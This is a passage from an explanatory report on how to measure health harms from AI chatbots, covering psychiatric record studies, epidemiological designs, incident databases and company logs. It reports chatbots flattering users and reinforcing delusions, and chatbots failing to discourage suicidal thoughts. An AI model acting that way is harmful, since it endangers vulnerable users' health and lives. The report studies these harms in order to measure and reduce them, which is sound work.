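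The notes also can't establish that chatbots made the 38 patients worse. A man may write to ChatGPT until dawn because he is already manic. In the American survey, 27.7% of young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% overall. If ill people ask chatbots more questions, records will link chatbots to illness even where the chatbots have no effect.

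Aarhus University states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship, but Reiter wrote that chatbot use "caused harm" in the 38 cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, went further and stated that chatbot use had "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides.

Østergaard argues that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is sensible advice to clinicians, because asking a patient about ChatGPT takes little effort. But his claim rests more on a plausible mechanism, chatbots' tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, than on the count of 38.

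### A search of American records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville examined their own records after seeing more patients with delusions involving AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people who had received mental health care. They found 73 patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI.

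Raters sorted the 73 into three groups. In 28 cases, a chatbot had apparently worsened the psychosis. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking for recipes. The raters agreed 86.1% of the time.

The 28 cases amount to 1.3 per 10,000 patients, compared with 7 per 10,000 in Denmark. Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. The Danish figure includes eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and counting only the 11 patients with delusions lowers it to 2 per 10,000. The two rates may be this close only because clinicians in both places record such cases about equally rarely.

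Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but record-keeping could produce the same pattern. Doctors ask newly psychotic patients what has changed recently in their lives, while patients with a long history of schizophrenia have years of notes in which someone might mention ordinary chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe. Only 3 of the 28 were classed as having been healthy before the chatbot brought on their symptoms. In 18, the chatbot had apparently amplified existing symptoms.

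Later searches of health records would be more useful if clinicians recorded chatbot use in more detail. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a guide to asking patients about chatbots, gives "uses ChatGPT" as an example of a note of little clinical use. It suggests recording how many hours a day the patient uses the chatbot, what for, and whether it has changed any important beliefs or treatment decisions.

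### One hundred patients under supervision

Doctors can also watch for harm as it happens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's experimental system for medical conversations. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked follow-up questions and then gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

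A physician watched every conversation by screen-sharing, with instructions to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the patient became very distressed or if the patient asked to stop. The physicians stopped none of the conversations but stepped in to comment three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

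AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases where the patient went on to see the clinician. That is a good result for a text conversation with no physical examination or access to the patient's records. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that this use of AI before an appointment is "safe and feasible". They showed that it was feasible, but their evidence that it was safe is limited. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. No patient needed sending to an emergency department, so the study didn't test the most important decision for someone with chest pain at home, which is whether to go to one. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. After each conversation,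 the supervisor went over it with the patient and corrected any errors, so a wrong answer was unlikely to hurt anyone.

### The rule of three

Even without those limits, 100 conversations are too few to rule out a serious risk. The largest risk that could remain is easy to calculate.

Suppose each patient has the same chance *p* of coming to harm. One patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* patients escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers then look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

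(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If nobody among *n* people comes to harm, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/*n*.

| People followed without any harm | Upper 95% limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
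| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

100 uneventful sessions can't rule out harm to 3% of patients. The Boston clinic has about 40,000 patients, and if all of them used AMIE once, 3% would be 1,200 people. Google switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 sessions, so the sessions with either model alone can't rule out harm to 6% of patients.

To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, researchers need to study about 30,000 people and find no harm in any of them. If they find one case, the upper limit on the risk rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of people studied, and they need about 47,000 people. This calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If researchers lose touch with the patients who did worst, finding no harm is very weak evidence of safety.

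Nor does the rule help with outcomes that happen anyway, such as heart attacks. For those, researchers need a comparison.

### Designs that include a comparison

Hutnyan wrote in *Patient use of AI chatbots* (September 2026) that medicine knows "next to nothing" about patients who use general-purpose chatbots for their own health care. Epidemiologists have standard study designs for questions like this, and most of those designs don't need a new trial.

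| Design | Harm it suits | Data it needs | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question at emergency departments | Late arrival, bad self-treatment, needless visits | The same questions to every patient, with times of onset and arrival | People who stay at home or die there never answer |
| Case-control comparison | Rare, serious outcomes with a clear diagnosis | Earlier AI use by patients with and without the outcome | Sicker people ask more questions, and staff question them harder |
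| Case-crossover | Sudden events soon after advice | Dated conversations | Early symptoms prompt people to ask |
| Time series | Common outcomes that could change quickly | Daily or weekly counts over a long period | Other changes at the same time, including more alert staff |
| Poison centre data | Wrong doses, mixtures and substitutions | Call notes that mention AI advice | People may ask a chatbot instead of calling |
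| Panel with donated conversations | Slow harm, and harm missing from records | Conversations and follow-up for every member | Volunteers differ from other users, and some drop out |

### A question for every emergency patient

A triage nurse could ask each patient, "Since this problem began, have you or anyone helping you asked an AI tool about it?" If the patient says yes, the nurse would ask what the tool advised and whether the advice sped up the visit, delayed it or made no difference. The question covers helpers because a patient's daughter, for example, may have asked the tool.

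Hospitals can question patients on a large scale. In *Comparing emergency medical service and walk-in patients in German emergency departments*, researchers asked 7,297 patients why they had come. Half cited the severity of their symptoms, 17.5% fear, and 7.1% the lack of an available family doctor or specialist. A hospital could add "an AI tool told me to come" to such a list, but that would find only people whom AI had sent in. To find patients whom AI had advised to wait, staff would also have to ask why they didn't come earlier.

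Nurses should ask every patient the question in the same words. If they ask only when they suspect a chatbot was involved, the number of recorded cases will rise with each news story about ChatGPT. Some patients will still keep quiet, perhaps out of embarrassment. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) asked 1,044 Polish adults whether they had used AI before an appointment and whether they had told the doctor. But they recruited through social media, where heavy AI users are probably easier to find, and they call their findings exploratory.

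Even if every patient accurately reported whether they had consulted a chatbot, their answers alone would not be enough to show harm. If 25% of patients with a burst appendix had consulted one, the share among everybody else might be at least as high.

### Case-control comparisons

A case-control study supplies the missing comparison. Researchers start with people who have had the bad outcome, find similar people who haven't, and compare what the two groups did beforehand. This works well for rare outcomes because researchers don't have to follow thousands of healthy people until a few fall ill.

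In appendicitis, for example, a long delay makes the appendix more likely to burst. Suppose that 60 of 200 patients with a burst appendix had asked a chatbot about their pain, compared with 80 of 400 patients whose appendix was intact. The odds of having asked are 60 to 140 in the first group and 80 to 320 in the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.7. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 2.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

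But the delay may have led to the question, because a man who lies at home in pain for three days has more time to ask ChatGPT about it. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only questions that patients asked in the first few hours after the pain began. People without a regular doctor may also ask chatbots more and reach hospital later for reasons unrelated to the advice, so researchers should compare patients with similar access to care.

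Staff could produce the whole result by questioning some patients more closely than others. Suppose chatbots had no effect and 25% of each group had asked one. Nurses who wonder why a patient came in so late might question him more closely, and so uncover 90% of chatbot use among patients with a burst appendix but only 60% among the others. The recorded shares would be 22.5% and 15%, for an odds ratio of 1.6. To prevent this, staff have to ask about chatbot use before the diagnosis is known, which is another reason to ask at triage.

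### Case-crossover studies

People who ask chatbots about their health differ from people who don't in ways that researchers can't fully measure, such as how anxious they are. A case-crossover study avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves at another time.

Suppose 200 people who accidentally took too much of a painkiller agree to share their chat logs. Researchers check whether each person asked a chatbot about the drug in the 24 hours before the overdose, and whether they did so in the same 24 hours a week earlier.

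| | Asked a week earlier | Did not ask a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked just before the overdose** | 5 | 30 |
| **Did not ask just before** | 10 | 155 |

The 160 people who asked on both days or neither don't affect the odds ratio, because their behaviour didn't differ between the two days. Of the rest, 30 asked only before the overdose and 10 only a week earlier, which gives an odds ratio of 30 ÷ 10 = 3. Each person's income, temperament and access to a doctor were much the same on both days, so these can't explain the difference.

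Pain can distort this comparison, because someone with a bad toothache takes more tablets and also asks more questions about them. The researchers could instead compare with an earlier day on which the person was in similar pain. If 20 people had asked only on that earlier day, the odds ratio would fall to 1.5, and with numbers this small, chance could explain it.

This design depends on dated logs, because few people can remember which day last week they asked about ibuprofen. It also works only when harm follows the advice quickly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes how some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. For them, the harm may already have begun in the week before, so there would be no ordinary period for comparison.

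### Model releases and outages

When a company changes a chatbot, millions of people start getting different answers at about the same time. An interrupted time series uses such a date to divide a long run of counts, such as weekly hospital admissions, into a before and an after. A simple version of the model is:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the release

Here *Y* is the number of admissions, "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, and "time since the release" stays at 0 until the release. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

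Researchers have so far applied the method mostly to what people write. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined how the mood and topics of an online forum about AI companions changed after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a retrospective analysis of another forum, found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Forum posts can suggest when to look for harm, but neither study examined the users or their medical records.

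In the Vanderbilt records, 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o. About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so an even spread would have put 16 cases after it. Bergson and colleagues note that the excess coincides with the model's known tendency to flatter users, but that their design can't establish cause. ChatGPT's audience also grew over the same period, as did the number of psychiatrists who had heard of "AI psychosis".

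The launch of a new product is a poor date to choose because people take it up gradually. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked the rise of em-dashes, which chatbots favour, in medical preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review) over 24 quarters. The share of preprints affected stayed near 4% for three quarters after ChatGPT's release, doubled in 2024, and reached 23.5% by the third quarter of 2025. The statistical model showed a change of slope but no upward jump. If psychosis admissions rose as slowly, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that changed in those years. An update to a chatbot that people already use is a better choice because it reaches users quickly.

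An outage is better still in one respect, since it happens without the news coverage that makes staff more alert. If ChatGPT's advice normally keeps people away from hospital, more of them should turn up when it stops working. But outages are short. Suppose a network of hospitals sees 10,000 emergency patients a day and chatbots keep another 100 away. Daily numbers would vary by about 100 through chance alone, so researchers couldn't detect the extra patients from a one-day outage. Sixteen such days would be enough, provided users didn't switch to another chatbot such as Gemini.

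Researchers can check whether something other than chatbots caused a change by also tracking an outcome that chatbots shouldn't affect, such as broken legs. They should also choose outcomes that don't depend on whether a doctor thinks to write "ChatGPT" in the notes. Total psychosis admissions don't, but 28 cases in more than three years would be too few to detect in Vanderbilt's totals, so a time series is better suited to harm that is common enough to change the total.

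### Poison centres

The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide had the kind of injury poison centres deal with every day. Members of the public and health professionals call the centres about overdoses, dangerous mixtures and things swallowed by mistake. The 53 American centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, according to America's Poison Centers (2026), and their shared database updates in near real time.

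The same database has already revealed a change after a drug approval. HealthDay's *GLP-1 Weight-Loss Boom Linked To Surge In Poison Control Calls* (2026) describes how Jordan Miller's team at the University of Texas at San Antonio compared calls before and after US regulators approved semaglutide for obesity in 2021. The centres had recorded roughly 1,000 to 1,500 cases a year involving this family of drugs, and by 2023 they recorded more than 8,000. The rise shows that poison centres can pick up a new problem within a couple of years, but not that each user faced a greater risk, because far more people were taking the drugs by then.

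Drugs have substance codes in the database but chatbot advice does not, so researchers would have to search the free-text notes for it. In *Impact of legalization on cannabis exposure calls*, a Canadian team started with calls that staff had coded as cannabis, read every note, and removed the calls where the code was wrong or the symptoms had another cause. A search for AI advice would need the same careful reading and could find only the cases where a caller mentioned the chatbot and a specialist wrote it down.

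The notes would also have to distinguish between AI advice that led to a poisoning and AI advice that led to the call. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a woman who took her husband's antidepressant by mistake, asked an AI platform what to do, and followed its advice to call the poison centre. A search of the notes for "AI" would find her call along with the harmful cases, although the advice was good.

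If people start asking ChatGPT about a swallowed battery instead of ringing a specialist, calls will fall but injuries may rise. Hospital admissions for poisoning would help to show whether a fall in calls reflects fewer injuries.

The stories that poison centres tell the public need checking as well. UVA Health, whose Blue Ridge Poison Center warns people against relying on AI, says the bromide patient "was told" that sodium bromide was a good replacement for salt, but his doctors never saw the conversation.

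### Panels that donate conversations

Most of these designs have no record of the patient's conversation with the chatbot. Asking patients doesn't always reveal what was said, because some admit to using a chatbot without saying what they told it, as *The Parallel Consultation* points out in its review of the psychiatric literature.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs shared by 19 people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Journalists had investigated and confirmed some of the events in the logs, so the evidence for those events is better than an unsupported account. But like the accounts sent to the Human Line Project, the logs come from people who already believed they had been harmed, so they can't show how often such harm happens.

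Donated logs can also be used to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 test cases from the transcripts of 18 people who reported such spirals. It gave current chatbots the conversation up to a certain point and compared their next reply with the one the user had originally received. The models still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. This test is much more realistic than a single question, but it measures the hazard rather than actual harm, because nobody acts on the new replies.

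To measure harm, researchers would have to recruit people before anything went wrong. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time and relate their outcomes to the release of new models, and Bergson and colleagues want such studies to include chat logs. A panel could start with a random sample of adults, both chatbot users and non-users. Members would automatically share their chatbot conversations about health, answer a short questionnaire every month and let researchers check their medical records. When a member asked a chatbot about chest pain, researchers could see what it advised, what she did next and what the hospital found.

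The closest existing study is of a chatbot built for mental health. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months. On average, their symptoms had improved considerably by the tenth week, though 57.2% of participants were in a group that didn't respond. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, a company that develops such systems. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to sign up for help when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved without the chatbot. Without a comparison group, it would have been just as hard to tell whether the chatbot had made anyone worse.

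A panel would have to be very large to find rare injuries. If chatbots seriously harmed one user in 5,000 each year, a panel of 10,000 users would contain about two cases a year. A panel that size would be far more useful for studying common events, such as delayed appointments, changed doses and near misses.

Volunteers may be healthier, more trusting or less concerned about privacy than other users. Someone who becomes convinced that researchers are spying on him will probably leave the panel just when his data would be most useful. Members may also stop asking embarrassing questions, or ask them in a chatbot they haven't connected to the panel.

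The researchers would also face an ethical problem. If they read conversations as they happen and see a chatbot tell a member with signs of a heart attack to go to bed, they have to call her. That would turn a possible harm into a near miss, as the supervisors in Boston stood ready to do. They could instead read the conversations only months later and learn what happens to people when no doctor is watching, but they would have to tell members clearly at the start that nobody will step in.

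## Rates of harm: incident counts divided by use

A panel like that would take years to build. In the meantime, anyone asking whether AI is becoming more dangerous is likely to turn to a database of incidents, where the monthly count has been rising. The count is hard to interpret because it is the product of three numbers:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose journalists report two people harmed by a chatbot's advice about chest pain in one year, and ten the next. The chatbot may have become five times as dangerous, five times as many people may have asked it about chest pain, or reporters may have started looking for such cases after a famous lawsuit. Harm per use, the amount of use, and the share of harms reported can also all change at once. If use and the share reported each tripled while harm per use fell by 44%, the count would still rise fivefold.

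### How an incident gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. People send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or one already in the archive. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in it. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, and most contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

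Editors of the AI Incident Database try to record harms and near misses and to leave out mere hazards. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually a product error, so they leave it out. The guide also warns researchers against using incident counts to compare products' safety without a good measure of exposure.

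The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there. If two articles about the same event appear more than four days apart, the monitor may list the event twice. It can also list many cases as one incident, as it did with the Danish psychiatric study, in which the researchers had identified 38 patients with possible harm.

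A harm enters either database only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI, keeps a record and tells someone, and a contributor or software then picks up the story and finds that it fits the definition. If half the remaining cases got through each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would reach the database. The case of the man whose chatbot mistook his heart attack for heartburn would probably be missed because nobody would connect the harm to AI.

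The incidents that reach public databases tend to be sudden, dramatic and reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three such databases. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. Slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event that anyone would report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That count may reflect how many people use ChatGPT, and how many journalists write about it, more than how safe it is.

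These biases would matter less for trends if they stayed constant, but they probably don't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two with opposite effects. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each new case less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that the second effect is much larger. If so, the databases understate the growth in incidents.

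*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the AIID against a much better record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state received up to 22 reports a month, while the AIID never listed more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20.

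Part of that mismatch reflects the AIID's wider scope, since its list also included crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising. But the AIID probably covers harm from advice less well than it covers crashes, because bad advice about chest pain, unlike a collision, usually leaves no visible damage and no company with a legal duty to report it.

### Sorting trends into classes

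Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to distinguish increases in danger from increases in use. An analyst starts with a *monitoring question* with four parts: the *subject* (who or what is at risk), the *opportunity* (what exposes them), the *risk event* (the harm to count) and the *timeframe*. For example, in a calendar year, how many American adults who ask a chatbot about chest pain reach hospital more than six hours late because of its answer?

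The analyst then estimates exposure and harm in two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available. The framework has four tiers:

1. Read the number directly from an authoritative source, such as a crash register.
2. Combine several partial sources.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the experts can't agree or their range runs from one value to more than a hundred times that value.

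Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure in each period and looks at which way both trends point.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still at risk |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: continue as before |

A question is Unclassifiable if the analyst can't establish one of the trends or if a trend is nearly flat. Three of the five questions that Mengesha and colleagues work through are Unclassifiable, including one on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

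"Mitigating" is a slightly misleading name, because total harm can grow while the rate falls. American regulators recorded 537 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The distance those vehicles drove rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.5.

### A worked case: conversations about suicide and self-harm

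The framework's main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of them the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

The incident databases were of little use. A language model searching the AIID found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were general stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The model also estimated how many people each story involved, and its total for 2025 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, almost all of it from two general stories. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained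 in 2024 and three in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimates from second-tier evidence. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% of them were in the United States. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60%. These figures imply that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from 34 million to 243 million.

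OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot and every week of both years, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The estimate of how many went badly is based on OpenAI's tests. It puts the share of undesired responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had updated its default model.

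| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Exposure tripled and the rate fell by 44%, so the class is Mitigating. (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but the conclusion is right.)

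The yearly totals don't show a sharp fall in the second half of 2025. A rough month-by-month reconstruction from the same inputs puts undesired conversations at an average of 200,000 a month in 2024, more than 600,000 in July 2025 and about 120,000 a month by the end of that year. Mengesha and colleagues write that absolute harm was increasing, which is true of the annual totals. If their assumptions are right, though, monthly harm had fallen below its 2024 average by autumn 2025. They acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period.

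### What the 58.6% means

The result comes with probabilities: 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating. To produce them, a computer draws random values for each of the four estimates, two of harm and two of exposure:

*X* = *X̄* × e^(σ*Z*), with σ = ln *u* ÷ 1.96

Here *X̄* is the estimate, *Z* is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and *u* is an uncertainty factor that the analyst chooses. If *u* is 2, the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and double it. Mengesha and colleagues chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and describe both as rough. For each draw, the computer calculates the two trends:

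exposure trend = ln(*E*₂ ÷ *E*₁)

rate trend = ln((*H*₂ ÷ *E*₂) ÷ (*H*₁ ÷ *E*₁))

The estimates themselves give +1.10 and −0.59. A trend between −0.05 and +0.05 counts as flat.

The 58.6% figure is much lower than the model's estimate of the chance that the rate fell. About 82% of draws land in Mitigating, 14% in Escalating and 4% in the flat band. The method then adjusts for doubt about direction. It subtracts the share of draws in which the rate rose from the share in which it fell, which leaves a little under 70%. Only this remainder is divided among the named classes, and the rest is assigned to Unclassifiable.

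The probabilities also depend heavily on the chosen factors. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, Mitigating would drop to about 39% and Unclassifiable would become the most likely class, at about 49%. The data do not determine which value is better.

### Where the fall in the rate comes from

Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by the number of conversations gives that share back. The 0.60 for 2024 is OpenAI's test result for GPT-4o, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how many people used chatbots each month. The work on web traffic and American users affects the exposure trend and those weights, but the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

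For those tests, OpenAI chose difficult examples that were likely to produce bad responses, and it states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". So 2.4 million and 4 million are not credible counts of conversations that went wrong, and the real numbers could be far lower.

The ratio of 0.56 is easier to defend. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the ratio would be the same. Comparing trends instead of levels has this advantage only if the gap between tests and ordinary use stayed constant. The gap could change if a company trains its models to handle difficult cases, because its test results may then improve faster than its everyday performance.

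OpenAI's other measures suggest smaller improvements. The worked case implies that undesired responses fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the October 2025 version of GPT-5. When clinicians compared the two models on 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found 52% fewer undesired responses. If the rate had fallen by 52% in August 2025 and stayed there, the ratio would be about 0.7. OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% compared with the version of GPT-5 it had released that August. It did not publish the rate before or after that change, though the calculation depends on that rate more than on any other number.

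### One company's figures for every chatbot

ChatGPT lost market share over the two years, which made it riskier to apply its numbers to competitors. Google's Gemini was the second most used chatbot, but Mengesha and colleagues note that Google had not released a comparable figure for its users as of May 2026. Most of the publicised suicides that families blame on a chatbot involve teenagers, many of whom use companion apps such as Character.AI. Those apps are designed to be engaging and agreeable, so their users may bring up suicide more often and get worse responses.

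If other chatbots had not improved at all in 2025, the ratio would again be about 0.7. If ChatGPT had also improved only by the clinicians' smaller estimate, the ratio would be about 0.8. The rate would still have fallen, but with the same uncertainty factors, the classifier would put about 70% of its weight on Unclassifiable.

### Users, conversations and people

OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, but the worked case counts each of those users as one conversation per week. Three separate conversations about suicide in one week therefore count once, while a single conversation continued over three weeks counts three times. The 12 million conversations in 2025 could involve 12 million Americans, or as few as 365,000 who returned in many different weeks. A service planning for people in crisis would need to know which figure is closer.

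This matters less for the trend, provided people's habits didn't change. A bigger problem is that the 0.15% comes from a single period in late 2025. Applying it to January 2024 assumes that people were just as likely to confide in a chatbot then, when far fewer were used to the idea. If they were less likely to, exposure more than tripled.

### A bad response is a hazard

Mengesha and colleagues define the harm in this case as the chatbot's response, but an undesired response is only a hazard, like the wrong answer to the man with chest pain. OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, so an undesired response can be anything from one that leaves out a helpline to one that encourages suicide. Clinicians who graded mental health responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

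A chatbot may have talked some people out of suicide, and Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm AI prevents from the harm it causes. The worked case is decent evidence that OpenAI's models gave fewer bad responses per difficult conversation by late 2025, but it includes no data on how many people were hurt.

### What company logs contain

A chatbot company has the best record of what people ask and what the chatbot answers. OpenAI used its logs to estimate how often three kinds of distress appear. The numbers of people in the table below are based on 800 million weekly users, roughly what ChatGPT had at the time.

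| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also covers implicit ones.

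OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the results. Suppose 1,500 of every million users really show signs of suicidal intent, and software catches 1,200 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, the company will count about 2,200 people. If it wrongly flags two in 1,000, the company will count about 3,200. The reported figure would rise by almost half with no change in anyone's mental health.

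The software can miss people as well. OpenAI has written that signs of risk may be subtle, spread across several messages or hidden in an otherwise ordinary conversation. In another post, OpenAI explained that it had failed to block some content because its software rated it as less serious than it was.

Slow harm is especially hard to find by grading one response at a time. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks such as work or school assignments and drifted into personal conversations over time. One noticed the change only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Every reply in such a history might pass a safety check. A company has all the messages, so it could look for the drift by following the same accounts over months,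 but it would have to decide what change in a person's behaviour counts as harm.

A chat log may record distress that nobody else knows about. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). But a log can't show whether a user who stops writing has recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

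Companies tend to publish what they can measure easily. In its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, OpenAI put their average use of ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day and said that nearly half of conversations with a break reminder paused or ended within five minutes. These figures, which come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting, don't measure wellbeing. A teenager who closes the app after a reminder may be going to bed, or may be just as unhappy as before.

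### Checking a company's figures

Outsiders can test a chatbot, but without its logs they often can't settle a dispute about the results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT sent parents no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could largely resolve this by publishing how often real conversations of this kind lead to an alert, and how quickly.

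The figures a company chooses to publish also depend on how hard it looks for harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that account bans and similar disclosures rise when a company invests in detection. A company that hires more reviewers will find more dangerous conversations and may appear worse than a competitor that hardly checks. Even OpenAI had only a very small team reading such chats, and it could not keep up with millions of messages, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

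Companies can share denominators more easily because they reveal nothing about individuals. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) introduced data from OpenAI Signals, which publishes aggregate figures on the use of personal ChatGPT accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. This category is too broad to use as a denominator for injuries because it groups questions about chest pain with every other kind of practical advice. A monthly count of users who ask whether a symptom needs a doctor, broken down by country and age, would be far more useful and no more intrusive.

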